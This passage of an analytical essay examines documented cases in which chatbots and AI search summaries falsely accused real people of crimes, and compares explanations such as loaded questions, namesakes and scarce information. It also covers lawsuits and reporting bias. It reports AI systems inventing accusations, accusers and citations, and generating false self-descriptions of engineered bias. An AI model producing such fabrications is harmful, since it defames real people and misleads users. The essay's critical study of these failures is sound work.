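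He may have been too cautious. OpenAI didn't introduce a memory that carries over between chats until 2024, so a fresh session in March 2023 should have been unaffected by earlier ones. The two results could differ just because ChatGPT's answers vary. If so, the name alone was sometimes enough to produce the false plea, and the question only made it more likely. Running each wording in twenty fresh sessions would have largely settled this.

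### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The record in Walters's lawsuit is unusually complete because OpenAI filed the log of the conversation. Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, was a friend of Walters and a board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington state, and Riehl wanted a summary of its complaint.

Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new chat, gave only the document's web address and asked for a list of "the different accusations or complaint against the defendant". ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet. He entered the address again, alone. This time ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and falsely described a lawsuit over embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it didn't name.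 When Riehl asked whether it could read the document, it answered yes and falsely identified the defendant as Mark Walters.

Riehl's request contained the word "accusations" and mentioned a defendant. The address contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint". None of this pointed to embezzlement or to Walters, and ChatGPT produced the embezzlement allegation before it produced a name. It then supplied a name for the role, much as it did after a list question. Simon Thorne pointed to shared aims as the link between Walters and the foundation, but OpenAI notes a closer one, his semi-official role as its spokesman.

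Riehl did keep pushing after the refusal, as OpenAI says, but before the first false summary he had only entered the same address a second time, which many people would do after a failed attempt. The next day, Riehl and Walters each re-entered the original requests word for word, and neither got the false story. Three attempts are too few to estimate how often the requests produce a false answer, but the differing results show that the requests alone didn't determine the answer.

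Riehl had seen several warnings. The terms of use warned that output might not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts", and a similar notice appeared below the text box throughout the chat. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link. It later added that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. The law professor Eric Goldman sets them out, with extracts from the judgment, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

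- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as "actual facts", given the warnings and what he already knew. Riehl himself didn't believe it.
- **No fault.** Walters presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. Cason refused to treat the release of a fallible model as negligence in itself, because that would make its developer liable for every error. As a public figure on this subject, Walters also had to meet the stricter standard of fault. He had "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that it would probably be false, in the words of the judgment quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025).
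- **No damages.** Walters conceded that the output hadn't harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Walters had argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, so users reasonably expect facts from it, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. OpenAI's own brief lends this some support, acknowledging in a footnote that Riehl at one point suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that weren't public. Riehl still had to check, although he was an experienced user, a friend of Walters and a director of the supposed victim.

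Goldman thinks that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, this kind of lawsuit has no future. Inforrm (2026), a British media-law blog, considers it an open question whether courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI more. None of the three grounds required Cason to decide what caused the false answer, so the judgment doesn't support the view that Riehl's questions were to blame.

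### Starbuck's lawsuits against Meta and Google

Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In 2025 he sued Meta over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Claims Journal reports. He and Meta settled. On 22 October 2025, about six months after suing Meta, he sued Google.

Starbuck's *Complaint* lists 22 statements that Google's models allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine falsely accused him of sexual misconduct, and four falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. The others included false claims about a criminal record and about his treatment of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. He says the models also invented accusers and attributed nonexistent articles to real journalists. Google hasn't argued that any of the statements are true. According to PPC Land, a company spokesman said the issues mostly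 concerned hallucinations in an earlier chatbot, Bard, that Google had addressed in 2023. But none of the 22 statements came from Bard.

The dates give some support to Google's claim that Starbuck induced the statements. His lawyers sent Google a second warning letter on 12 August. The listed statements begin two days later, and 15 of the 22 fall within the first eight days, as one would expect if someone were deliberately collecting examples. That doesn't make the examples unfair, since a person whose complaints have had no effect has good reason to check whether the problem continues.

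The complaint quotes few of the questions. One asked Gemma whether the plaintiff had been accused of sexual assault. Gemma called this a very serious question requiring extreme caution, then gave a detailed false account of an accuser who doesn't exist. Another asked how many victims he had, and Gemma falsely answered that at least eight women had come forward. Like Volokh's later questions to ChatGPT, this one builds on an earlier falsehood, because someone who asks for the number of victims has already accepted that there are some.

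The false claim about the Capitol is harder to attribute to the questions. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day, but two companies' systems placed him at the riot, and he says Google's did so repeatedly over several weeks. The names of the invented accusers, by contrast, changed from one answer to the next. Text about conservative activists often mentions the riot, so his name may be linked to it in both companies' training data. If so, this would be one of the role errors.

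Starbuck also alleges that other people got false answers without his involvement. He says a woman asked him about the accusations after someone in her mothers' group asked Google's AI for a "biography" of him, and that a stranger believed, for the same reason, that he had been at the riot. If the group member asked only for a biography, misuse can't explain the answer. But the complaint doesn't name either person or quote what anyone typed.

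In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July. Delaware's standard at this stage is low, so Adams asked only whether Starbuck's account was possible. She had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour, so she declined to assume that manipulative questions had produced the output. She also distinguished the case from Walters's, in which Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including about the warnings that Riehl saw. Adams had no evidence of which warnings anyone saw. Delaware also doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that readers believed the statement. Starbuck says he had notified Google before the 22 statements appeared, whereas OpenAI learned of its error from Walters's lawsuit.

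The next stage could test the explanation properly. If Google kept records of the conversations, they would show what users typed before each of the 22 statements and whether strangers got similar answers to neutral questions.

### One question and two Google models

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, raised Starbuck's case at a Senate hearing. A Google executive replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was working to reduce them. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a similar answer about her. Somebody had asked Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma falsely answered that a state trooper had accused her during her campaign for the state senate in 1987, and gave links to news articles. The accuser and the articles don't exist, and she ran for the state senate in 1998.

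Among the well-known cases, this is the clearest example of a question that carries an accusation. The user supplied both the name and the crime, and the model added only a date, a setting and some links. The case is also evidence against the idea that famous people are fairly safe from such questions. One possible reason is that Gemma models are small, and a small model may retain little about a senator's early career even if she is very well documented on the web.

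Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but developers could still download it. In a second letter, Blackburn reported that Gemini, Google's main model, made no false accusation when asked the same question. The question alone was therefore not enough to cause the false answer, though it may have been necessary. Blackburn concluded that Google knew how to prevent such answers and had released Gemma without the safeguards. She may be right, although a larger model would probably make fewer errors of this kind even without them.

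### The charge of political bias

Blackburn doesn't think the question explains her case. She accuses Google's models of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", and Starbuck makes a similar charge. Turley raised the possibility of bias in 2023 but conceded that it might not explain what happened to him.

The charge could be true even if nobody at Google planned the bias, and Blackburn allows that the cause may be biased training data. If the text a model learns from contains more accusations against conservatives, the model will be more likely to produce an accusation after a conservative's name. Safety training could have a similar effect if the people who write and grade the practice examples are quicker to notice a smear against a progressive. The model would then learn to decline questions that carry an accusation more reliably when they are about progressives, even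 if it had read equally hostile text about both sides. The victims seem to fit this pattern, since Turley, Walters, Starbuck and Blackburn are all conservatives or gun-rights advocates.

Starbuck's most striking evidence is text that Gemini generated about itself. In response to a user's prompt, it generated a statement attributing its false claims about him to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree. It also generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams let both statements count as allegations at this stage because she couldn't rule out that the system could examine its own design.

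But Volokh, in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, doesn't regard such "admissions" as evidence. A model produces statements about its maker's motives the same way it produces statements about Starbuck, by predicting what comes next. Nothing suggests that Gemini had access to records of what executives wanted or of how many people had read its answers. Asking whether Google built its model to harm someone also carries an accusation, this time against Google, and a model that invents crimes for Starbuck would probably invent some for Google too. For example, according to Starbuck's complaint, Bard stated that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him, which he says never happened.

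The complaint includes one comparison between politicians of different views. Bard had produced arguments for executing Starbuck, but it refused to argue that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive congresswoman, should be put to death for offending people. This is weak evidence of political bias because the two requests were not equivalent. According to the complaint, Bard based its arguments about Starbuck on the false picture of him as an extremist that it had already generated. The complaint describes no such preparation for the request about Ocasio-Cortez. She is also far more famous, and one prompt about each person isn't enough to distinguish political bias from chance. Besides, arguing for someone's execution is different from inventing facts about them.

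The list of conservative victims doesn't establish a bias either, because it leaves out everyone who never complained, as well as known victims who don't fit that pattern. Schaake represented a social-liberal party in the European Parliament, and nobody has suggested that politics played a part in the cases of Holmen, Bernklau or MacIsaac.

Showing bias would require asking the same questions about similar people from both parties and counting the false accusations. Blackburn, Starbuck and Turley don't cite such a comparison, and nobody seems to have published one, so bias in false accusations has neither been shown nor ruled out. Research on political bias in chatbots mostly looks at the opinions they express, but a model could lean left in its opinions and still invent crimes equally often for members of both parties.

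The test would be fairly easy, because anyone can download Gemma. Researchers could take 250 Republican and 250 Democratic politicians, match them for how much is written about them online, and ask Blackburn's question about each. If Gemma invented an accusation against 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the difference would be just large enough to be unlikely by chance. The researchers would first have to exclude real accusations, so that they didn't count them as Gemma's inventions.

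### When the question was neutral

Neither politics nor loaded wording can explain the cases where users asked about a person without mentioning any wrongdoing. Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and Bernklau gave Copilot only his name and location. Supporters of the fourth explanation can reply that a neutral question may follow loaded ones. This is a real possibility for Holmen, because most of his chat is missing.

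It is much less plausible for a search engine, which normally answers each query separately. The Munich publishers' case falls in between because Google's autocomplete had suggested the word for "scam". But Bing attributed another man's conviction to Jeffery Battle after a search for his name alone, and James Keene alleges that a search for his net worth brought up a false claim that he was a murderer.

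## Sorting the documented cases by type of victim

Each of the four explanations fits one case especially well: Holmen for scarce information, Battle for a namesake, Bernklau for proximity to crime and Blackburn for a loaded question. Coding every case by the same rules shows how many other cases each explanation fits, and how often two or three explanations fit the same case.

### Coding rules

Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, divides AI libel into four forms: hallucination, juxtaposition (true facts about two people that seem to be about one), misquotation and the omission of a crucial fact. This helps a court decide what is wrong with a text, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote it. Browning puts the false accusations against Hood and Starbuck together under hallucination, though Hood had exposed the real bribery and Starbuck had no known connection with the Capitol riot.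 The table below records the circumstances of each case instead, by these rules:

1. Each row covers one victim and one company's systems. Starbuck therefore has two rows, while the two Munich publishers share one.
2. The row describes the first known answer that falsely accused the victim of wrongdoing.
3. "A lot" published means a well-known person, "some" a semi-public one and "almost nothing" a private one. Scarce information fits semi-public and private people, and firms in the same position.
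4. A namesake fits if the accusation matches another person or firm with a similar name.
5. Proximity fits if published text had already put the victim's name near the wrong, or near the same kind of wrong by others.
6. The question fits if it named a wrong.
7. "Probably" counts as a fit. "Unknown" and "none known" don't.

Starbuck's dispute with Meta shows why only the first answer counts. In August 2024 somebody posted a screenshot on X in which Meta's chatbot falsely placed him at the riot, and he complained publicly the same day. In December, according to the complaint that Browning summarises, the chatbot falsely stated that photos showed him there and that he had denied taking part. Either the system had found his denial online, or it had generated one because accused people usually deny the charge. If it had found the denial, his own public complaint had linked his name to the riot,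 much as Turley's article about ChatGPT did for Bing.

According to Carrier Management (2025), Starbuck says Google's Bard falsely linked him with a white nationalist in December 2023. That isn't an accusation of a crime, so his Google row starts with the statements of August 2025.

A few similar disputes are not in the table. Grybniak's two lawsuits concern a real accusation that Google's and X's systems allegedly overstated. The false court judgment against Lemley comes from a research paper, not a court file, official complaint or news report. Browning also discusses Mecum Auctions, a car auctioneer that sued the review site Trustpilot in 2025 over a review it considered false. Mecum blamed Trustpilot's AI, but the review appeared under a user's name, and the AI tool's clearest role was approving it. The Volokh Conspiracy counts Grybniak's suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in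 American courts. The table contains seven other American suits, so it is probably complete for the United States up to June 2026, but not for the rest of the world.

Hood is hard to code, but he counts towards two explanations. Scarce information fits because he had no full public biography, though newspapers had written about the bribery scandal and his work as mayor, so the right entry is "some". Proximity fits because reports of the scandal put his name near the bribes. The namesake and prompt explanations don't count, because nobody has identified a namesake or published what the residents typed.

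### The cases side by side

An asterisk marks a case in which the plaintiff's own allegations are the only evidence of what the system wrote.

| Case | System | Answer from | Question | Published about the victim | Namesake | Name near real wrongdoing | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaake, 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Unknown | List | A lot | None known | None known | Terrorism |
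| Hood, 2023 | ChatGPT | Memory | Unknown | Some | None known | Yes, he exposed it | Bribery |
| Turley, 2023 | ChatGPT | Memory | List | A lot | None known | None known | Sexual harassment |
| Walters, 2023 | ChatGPT | Memory | Request to summarise a lawsuit | A lot | None known | None known | Embezzlement |
| Battle, 2023 | Bing | Search | Person | Some | Yes | None known | Seditious conspiracy |
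| Bernklau, 2024 | Copilot | Unknown | Person | Some | None known | Yes, he reported on it | Child abuse, fraud |
| Holmen, 2024 | ChatGPT | Memory | Person | Almost nothing | None known | None known | Murder |
| Starbuck, 2024 | Meta AI | Unknown | Unknown | A lot | None known | Unknown | Part in the Capitol riot |
| Wolf River, 2024* | AI Overview | Search | Accusation | Some | None known | Probably, through its trade | Deceptive sales |
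| Keene, 2025* | AI Overview | Search | Person | A lot | None known | Yes, he informed on it | Murder |
| Starbuck, 2025* | Gemma and other Google models | Mostly memory | Accusation, where known | A lot | None known | None known | Sexual misconduct |
| Blackburn, 2025 | Gemma | Memory | Accusation | A lot | None known | None known | Rape |
| MacIsaac, 2025 | AI Overview | Search | Unknown | A lot | Surname only, by his account | None known | Sex offences |
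| Munich publishers, 2026 | AI Overview | Search | Accusation | Some | Partly similar name | None known | Scams |
| Murray, 2026* | AI Overview | Search | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sex crimes |

It was hard to decide whether some cases needed an asterisk. Wolf River's complaint reproduces the false text at length, but when Browning repeated the searches he couldn't get the same results, apparently because Google had switched off the Overview. In his complaint, Keene names other people who he says saw similar results and mentions a private apology from Google, but both are still his allegations. Meta, by contrast, apologised to Starbuck in public. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, called the results "unacceptable" and admitted that an earlier fix hadn't solved the underlying problem. MacIsaac has no asterisk because the First Nation that cancelled his concert apologised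 to him.

Holmen and Blackburn have no asterisk either, because neither is suing. But the evidence for the false answer about Holmen is a screenshot his own side published, so his case isn't much better supported than Wolf River's.

### How many cases each explanation fits

Seven of the 15 cases fit exactly one explanation, five fit more than one, and three fit none. Without the four cases marked with an asterisk, the figures are five, four and two.

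| Explanation | Fits, out of all 15 | Is the only one that fits | Fits, out of the 11 without an asterisk | Is the only one that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce information | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Namesake | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Proximity to wrongdoing | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The question | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Scarce information fits six cases, as many as the question does, but this is much weaker support than the count suggests. Nearly everyone is private or semi-public, so a system that accused people at random would accuse almost no one else. Eight of the 15 rows concern well-known people, though they may also be more likely to hear about a false accusation and get it into the news. Five of the six cases that scarce information fits, all but Holmen's, also fit another explanation.

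The question asked is the only explanation recorded for the cases of Schaake, Turley and Blackburn, and for Starbuck's dispute with Google. All four cases involve well-known people, for whom the coding rules don't allow scarce information as an explanation, so some of the question's lead over other explanations comes from the rules. The classification of Starbuck's dispute is also uncertain, because few of the questions are known and some may have been neutral.

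Keene is the only case that falls under proximity alone, so none remains once the asterisked cases are excluded. Even his case may belong in another category. According to Bot Mutiny, his complaint alleges that an Overview about his net worth stated that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity". This reads as if the system had chosen between two people called Keene. Nobody has identified a criminal with that name who matches the false accusation, and the system could have written the same sentence after confusing him with the man he informed on. But if such a namesake existed, Keene would belong with Battle.

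None of the explanations fits Murray, Walters or Starbuck's dispute with Meta. Too little is known about the Murray and Starbuck cases to classify them. Walters's case is harder to account for because its record is nearly complete. He says his radio show draws 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment, so he is hardly obscure. The journalist's request mentioned accusations against a defendant but didn't specify any wrongdoing. A looser rule would count that as a loaded question, leaving only the other two cases unexplained.

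### The falsehood and the crime

If scarce information counts as explaining only the falsehood, a loaded question only the crime, and a namesake or proximity both, the 15 cases divide as follows:

- **Both the falsehood and the crime:** seven cases (Hood, Battle, Bernklau, Wolf River, Keene, MacIsaac and the Munich publishers).
- **Only the falsehood:** Holmen.
- **Only the crime:** four cases (Schaake, Turley, Blackburn and Starbuck's dispute with Google).
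- **Neither:** three cases (Walters, Murray and Starbuck's dispute with Meta).

In all seven cases with a full explanation, the false accusation seems to have come from a real one against somebody else. This is partly due to the definitions, since a namesake or proximity counts only if there was a real wrong to misattribute. But the definitions didn't guarantee that there would be seven such cases, or that no case would combine only scarce information and a loaded question. That combination would also be a full explanation, and it sounds common. For example, an employer who has heard a rumour might well ask a chatbot whether a job applicant has a conviction.

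In the four cases where the question is the only explanation that fits, it is unclear why the models didn't answer no or name real culprits. The table may measure the wrong kind of scarcity, since it records how much the public could read about a person, while a model's answer depends on how much the model retained and whether that covered the point in question. Gemma, for example, may have retained little about Blackburn's early career. If she counted as poorly known to Gemma, scarce information would explain why its answer was false, and the question would explain why that answer involved a crime.

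### Answers from memory and answers from search

Six of the false answers came from memory and six from search, and for three the source is unclear. Five of the six from memory contained an accusation that seems to be invented. In the sixth, about Hood, the bribery really happened. Five of the six from search seem to have taken a real accusation against somebody else, such as another man's conviction or a lawsuit against other solar companies, and applied it to the victim. The exception is the answer about Murray, if he is right that Google's system made up the charge.

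If the source of an answer had no effect on the kind of error, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but not strong by the usual statistical standards. The calculation also treats the 12 cases as a random sample, which they aren't.

Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern. The easiest mistake for a system that has retrieved pages about a crime is to attribute that crime to the wrong person, whereas a model that answers from memory has to produce the details itself.

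Some lawyers' accounts of these cases miss this difference. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) describes a "remarkably consistent" pattern in which the false output has no traceable source or cites invented ones. This fairly describes Walters's case and Starbuck's dispute with Google, the paper's main examples. But Bing's false summary about Battle linked to a real Wikipedia page about the other man, and the Overviews about Wolf River and the Munich publishers also cited real pages.

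In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, Wang and Musser write that a model is likely to make up a plausible answer when its training data doesn't cover a question. Their three examples match the cases of Hood, Bernklau and Battle, in which the systems attributed real crimes to the wrong person. The Holmen case, in which the system made up the crime, would have been a much better example.

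The answers from memory and the answers from search also came mostly from different products. Four of the six answers from memory came from ChatGPT and the other two mainly from Gemma, while five of the six from search came from AI Overviews. The questions differed too. Three of the five invented accusations followed a question about wrongdoing, and a fourth followed a request about a lawsuit. Any of these differences could explain some of the pattern.

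Another problem is that borrowed accusations are much easier to recognise in answers from search. The judges in Munich had linked pages to check, but an answer from memory comes with none. Hood could recognise the bribery case because he had taken part in it. If ChatGPT had attached an obscure foreign bribery case to a mayor with no connection to it, that mayor would not have known where the story came from, and people would probably have called it an invention.

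The same could be true of some accusations that look invented. ChatGPT's false story about Turley, for example, might have started from a real complaint against a different professor. ChatGPT made up the newspaper article it cited, but it may not have made up everything else. So the true share of accusations from memory that were borrowed could be higher than one in six, and the contrast with search could be smaller.

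The victims also seem to have changed. Of the six answers from memory, four were about well-known people and none was about a business. Of the six from search, two were about well-known people, three were about semi-public people or firms, and one was about Murray, whose position is unknown. Two of these six victims were businesses. Search plausibly puts firms at greater risk, because customers look them up before buying, and a company can easily share part of its name or its trade with a dishonest competitor.

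But differences this small could easily be due to who was asking. In 2023 law professors and journalists were testing chatbots on people they had heard of, whereas people who look up a solar contractor are usually potential customers. Search engines were also harming people like the contractor years before ChatGPT. Browning describes a German who won a defamation case against Google because autocomplete had added "fraud" to his name. The shift to search has clearly changed the evidence that a false accusation leaves behind, but whether it has changed the typical victim is much less certain.

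The effect of search is also hard to separate from that of better models. ChatGPT stopped producing the false story about Holmen after it began searching the web. The false story about Hood disappeared too, but he attributed this to GPT-4, a newer model that correctly described him as a whistleblower. He gave the improvement as one reason for not suing, along with the cost and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the false answers. If newer models make fewer errors from memory, the share of errors that come from search will rise even if search is no more error-prone than before.

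### The limits of fifteen cases

Fifteen cases are too few to rank the explanations. Confusion with a namesake could explain three of them (20%), and the user's question could explain six (40%). Even if these cases were a random sample of all false accusations by chatbots, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 45% for namesakes and from about 20% to 64% for questions. The ranges overlap so much that namesakes could be the more common cause.

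With so few cases, how a single one is coded matters a great deal. No case would fall under "namesake" alone if MacIsaac is wrong about the other man. Two cases, rather than one, would fall under "scarce information" alone if Walters counts as semi-public.

The table can't show which company's systems are most dangerous either. Google accounts for seven rows, OpenAI for four, and Microsoft and Meta for two each, but to compare them we would need to know how many questions about people each company's systems answer. Many people read Google's AI Overviews without choosing to consult an AI system, so even a low error rate could produce many victims.

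A few cases allow a better comparison because more than one system answered about the same person. According to Starbuck's complaint against Meta, ChatGPT and Grok identified the Meta chatbot's accusations as false and refused to repeat them. Volokh notes that Google's alleged falsehoods about Starbuck were largely different from Meta's, although both companies' systems falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. In the list that Adams reproduces, Google's claim about the riot first appears on 15 August 2025, after news coverage of Starbuck's lawsuit against Meta had linked his name to the riot. Gemma falsely accused Blackburn and Gemini didn't, and her name and fame can't explain the difference because they were the same for both.

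## How the known victims were found, and who is missing

All 15 cases are known because somebody noticed the false accusation, the victim heard about it, and a court, a regulator or a newspaper took an interest. Most false accusations probably never get that far, because normally only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person has no particular reason to contact the stranger it describes.

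### How the victims found out

| How the false accusation came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The victim or the victim's staff came across it | Holmen, Bernklau, Wolf River |
| Somebody else came across it | Schaake, Hood, Turley, Walters, Starbuck (Meta) |
| The victim lost work or faced confrontations | MacIsaac, Murray (by his own account) |
| Unclear | Battle, Keene, Starbuck (Google), Blackburn, the Munich publishers |

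Holmen and Bernklau both asked a chatbot about themselves. This is an unreliable way to discover an error, because the answers vary. If a system falsely accuses someone in one answer out of 20, a person who checks once has a 95% chance of missing it. After ten checks, the chance is still about 60%. The person also has to ask the chatbot that makes the error.

The people who found false claims about somebody else were not typical users. Schaake's colleague and Volokh were researchers, and Walters's friend was a journalist. Hood heard from local residents, but they knew his name because he was their mayor. Most people's friends would warn them about a false claim, but few people have friends who ask chatbots about them and so might find one.

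MacIsaac learned of the false summary from the hosts who cancelled his concert. Murray alleges that his partner's family confronted him, and that the people who cleaned his home stopped coming after their mother heard the false accusation, Reason reports. These people all had some connection with MacIsaac or Murray, and breaking it off called for an explanation. Wolf River's customers had signed contracts, so they too had to say why they were backing out. An employer with 80 applications can discard one without giving a reason, so the applicant may never learn of a false claim.

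Keene's may be another case in which somebody else noticed and told the victim. He complained to Google on 27 May 2025, three days after the first of the Overviews he lists, and Reason reports that family members, friends and acquaintances allegedly saw two of them.

Victims also differ in how easily they can get a company's attention. In December 2023 Starbuck complained on X about Google's Bard and tagged the company's chief executive. According to the allegations that Adams summarises, a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Holmen got a template reply from OpenAI. Starbuck's fame didn't get the problem fixed either, but it left him with dated posts and emails, which he now uses as evidence that Google knew about it.

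### How far the record could mislead

Suppose a country has 10,000 well-known people and 10,000 private ones, and chatbots falsely accuse 1% of each group. The well-known people check their names ten times as often, so they are ten times as likely to find out. Once they know, they are also ten times as likely to hire a lawyer and sue.

| | Well-known people | Private people |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the country | 10,000 | 10,000 |
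| Falsely accused | 100 | 100 |
| Find out | 50 (50%) | 5 (5%) |
| Sue, out of those who find out | 10 (20%) | 0.1 (2%) |

About ten well-known people would appear in court files, and there is a roughly 90% chance that no private person would. Anyone who read the files would conclude that chatbots accuse only famous people, although both groups faced the same risk.

The two tenfold differences multiply to a hundredfold one. In general:

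recorded cases per person = a × f × h

Here a is the chance that chatbots falsely accuse someone, f is the chance that an accused person finds out, and h is the chance that a person who finds out sues. Suppose f and h are each ten times as high for well-known people as for others. Well-known people would then have to appear in court files more than 100 times as often per head before the files were evidence that chatbots accused them more often. If f and h were each three times as high, the threshold would be nine.

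Private people vastly outnumber well-known ones. If chatbots falsely accused 9,900 of 990,000 private people and 100 well-known people, and about ten in each group sued, the court files would be evenly split although 99% of the victims were private. The real cases are split about as evenly, with eight of the 15 concerning well-known people.

The distortion also affects how common each of the four explanations appears. Suppose loaded questions caused every accusation against the well-known people in this larger country, and scarce information caused every accusation against the private ones. The two causes would look equally common in court, although scarce information caused 99 in 100 accusations. Nobody seems to have measured how often real people check their names or how many victims consult a lawyer, so the true distortion could be much smaller or larger than this.

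### What the law filters out

The American rule that public figures must prove the defendant knew a statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was, comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a civil case usually needs. Adams notes that the knowledge must also belong to the people responsible for the publication, not just to the company as a whole.

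A public figure who sues a newspaper for defamation has to show what its reporters and editors knew. No employee normally reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so plaintiffs have to show the company's knowledge some other way. Starbuck and Keene both rely on having told Google about false statements that then continued or changed. A public figure whose first complaint leads to a quick correction has a much weaker case, so lawsuits by public figures probably over-represent errors that are hard to fix.

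On its own, the rule should make well-known people less common among plaintiffs, because private individuals usually have to show only negligence. Yet people who face the harder standard brought four of the nine known American suits. Walters and Keene each brought one, and Starbuck brought two. Either chatbots accuse such people more often, or these people's greater ability to discover the accusations and pay for lawyers outweighs the rule, but the number of suits isn't enough to tell which.

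A defamation plaintiff must also show that someone else read the statement. American courts can presume that somebody read a newspaper article, but a chatbot gives each answer to a single user, who may be hard to trace. Adams accepted a general description of the people who read the statements about Starbuck at this stage, but Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two strangers who had approached Starbuck would probably be a problem later. Keene has named some readers, according to Bot Mutiny. The company's logs might identify readers whom a victim can't name, but a plaintiff usually can't demand the logs before filing suit.

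Suing is also slow and expensive. Starbuck's case against Google took nine months to get past the motion to dismiss. Fuller (2026), in *Defamation by AI*, warns that disputes over knowledge and negligence often require expensive discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. He is writing about the burden on defendants, but plaintiffs also have to pay lawyers for discovery. Hood gave cost as one of his reasons for not suing.

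A claim therefore has to be worth a lot of money, or the plaintiff has to care about more than money. Benesch advises plaintiffs' lawyers to document lost business, withdrawn invitations and damaged relationships, and warns that a single hallucination makes a hard case. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) points out that Wolf River can put a figure on the contracts it lost. A tenant who never heard back from a landlord can't do this.

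European data protection law suits private people much better than defamation law does. Under its accuracy rule, Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone else read the false statement, that it caused him a loss, or what anyone at OpenAI knew. But noyb wrote his complaint and publicised it. If other people have complained to their national authorities without that kind of help, their cases may never have become public.

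European businesses can also go to an ordinary court. The Munich publishers, who already had lawyers, unlike most private people, won their preliminary injunction about four months after the false Overviews appeared. The court treated Google as directly responsible, according to a summary quoted on Techdirt's *liability* page.

### The count of American lawsuits

The Volokh Conspiracy's count of American suits over AI libel reached nine in June 2026, with Grybniak's two. A separate list, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v AI companies* (2025), included six by early November 2025, three against Google and one each against Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Volokh's count is also six without Murray's suit and Grybniak's two, so the number grew by half in about seven months.

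The latest known total is still nine suits, brought by seven plaintiffs. Google is the defendant in five. The index of Reason's series showed no tenth suit when it listed the July ruling in Starbuck's favour, and the main developments since then concern an existing case, Keene's.

Only three of the nine are no longer in court. Walters lost. Starbuck and Meta settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone. Battle's dispute went to a private arbitrator, and BCLP says the public may never learn how it ended.

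When cases end privately, evidence about what caused the errors also stays hidden. Meta's records might show what users had typed before its chatbot falsely placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot, and whether it had retrieved any web pages. Because the case was settled, no court will examine those records, and the cause may never be known.

### What incident databases add

Several organisations keep public databases of harm involving AI. The largest is the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, combined 7,027 entries from the monitor with 1,478 from a repository called AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. All three collect incidents from published reports, mostly news. Readers can find cases in them that they would otherwise miss, but a victim whom no journalist has written about is unlikely to be in any of them.

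To study how companies, courts and others responded to these incidents, the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every response mentioned in one article per entry. It found at least one response in 6,902 of the 9,705 articles, or 71%. The researchers sorted the responses using an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks, to which they had to add categories such as legal action, compensation, restrictions on a product and denial. Depending on the database, 77% to 81% of the classified entries contained at least one of the added categories.

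These percentages pool AI incidents of every kind, so they don't show how companies respond to false accusations. More relevant here, the researchers warn that lawsuits, regulators' orders and public statements tend to reach the news, while companies mostly keep retraining and other technical fixes to themselves. If a private person complains and the company quietly corrects the answer, there may be no article and so no entry. ChatGPT's old list of blocked names suggests that companies may know of complaints that the public doesn't, although OpenAI never explained how each name got onto it.

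A lawsuit can put a case into a database long after the error occurred. OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026) is dated 24 July, the day of the ruling in Starbuck's case, although the false statements in his lawsuit are from the previous year. The entry's summary is AI-generated and seems to mix up two products. It attributes the false accusations of sexual assault to Bard, but those in the lawsuit date from August 2025 or later, well after Google merged Bard into Gemini.

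The classifications can also be odd. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* lists the affected stakeholders as "Consumers", but MacIsaac was the subject of the false summary. A researcher who sorted the entries by type of victim could easily overlook him.

Adding up the entries would create another distortion because the same incident can appear in more than one database. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove these duplicates before their analysis. A widely reported case is presumably more likely to appear in all three databases, which would further inflate the share of well-known victims.

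### The people who are probably missing

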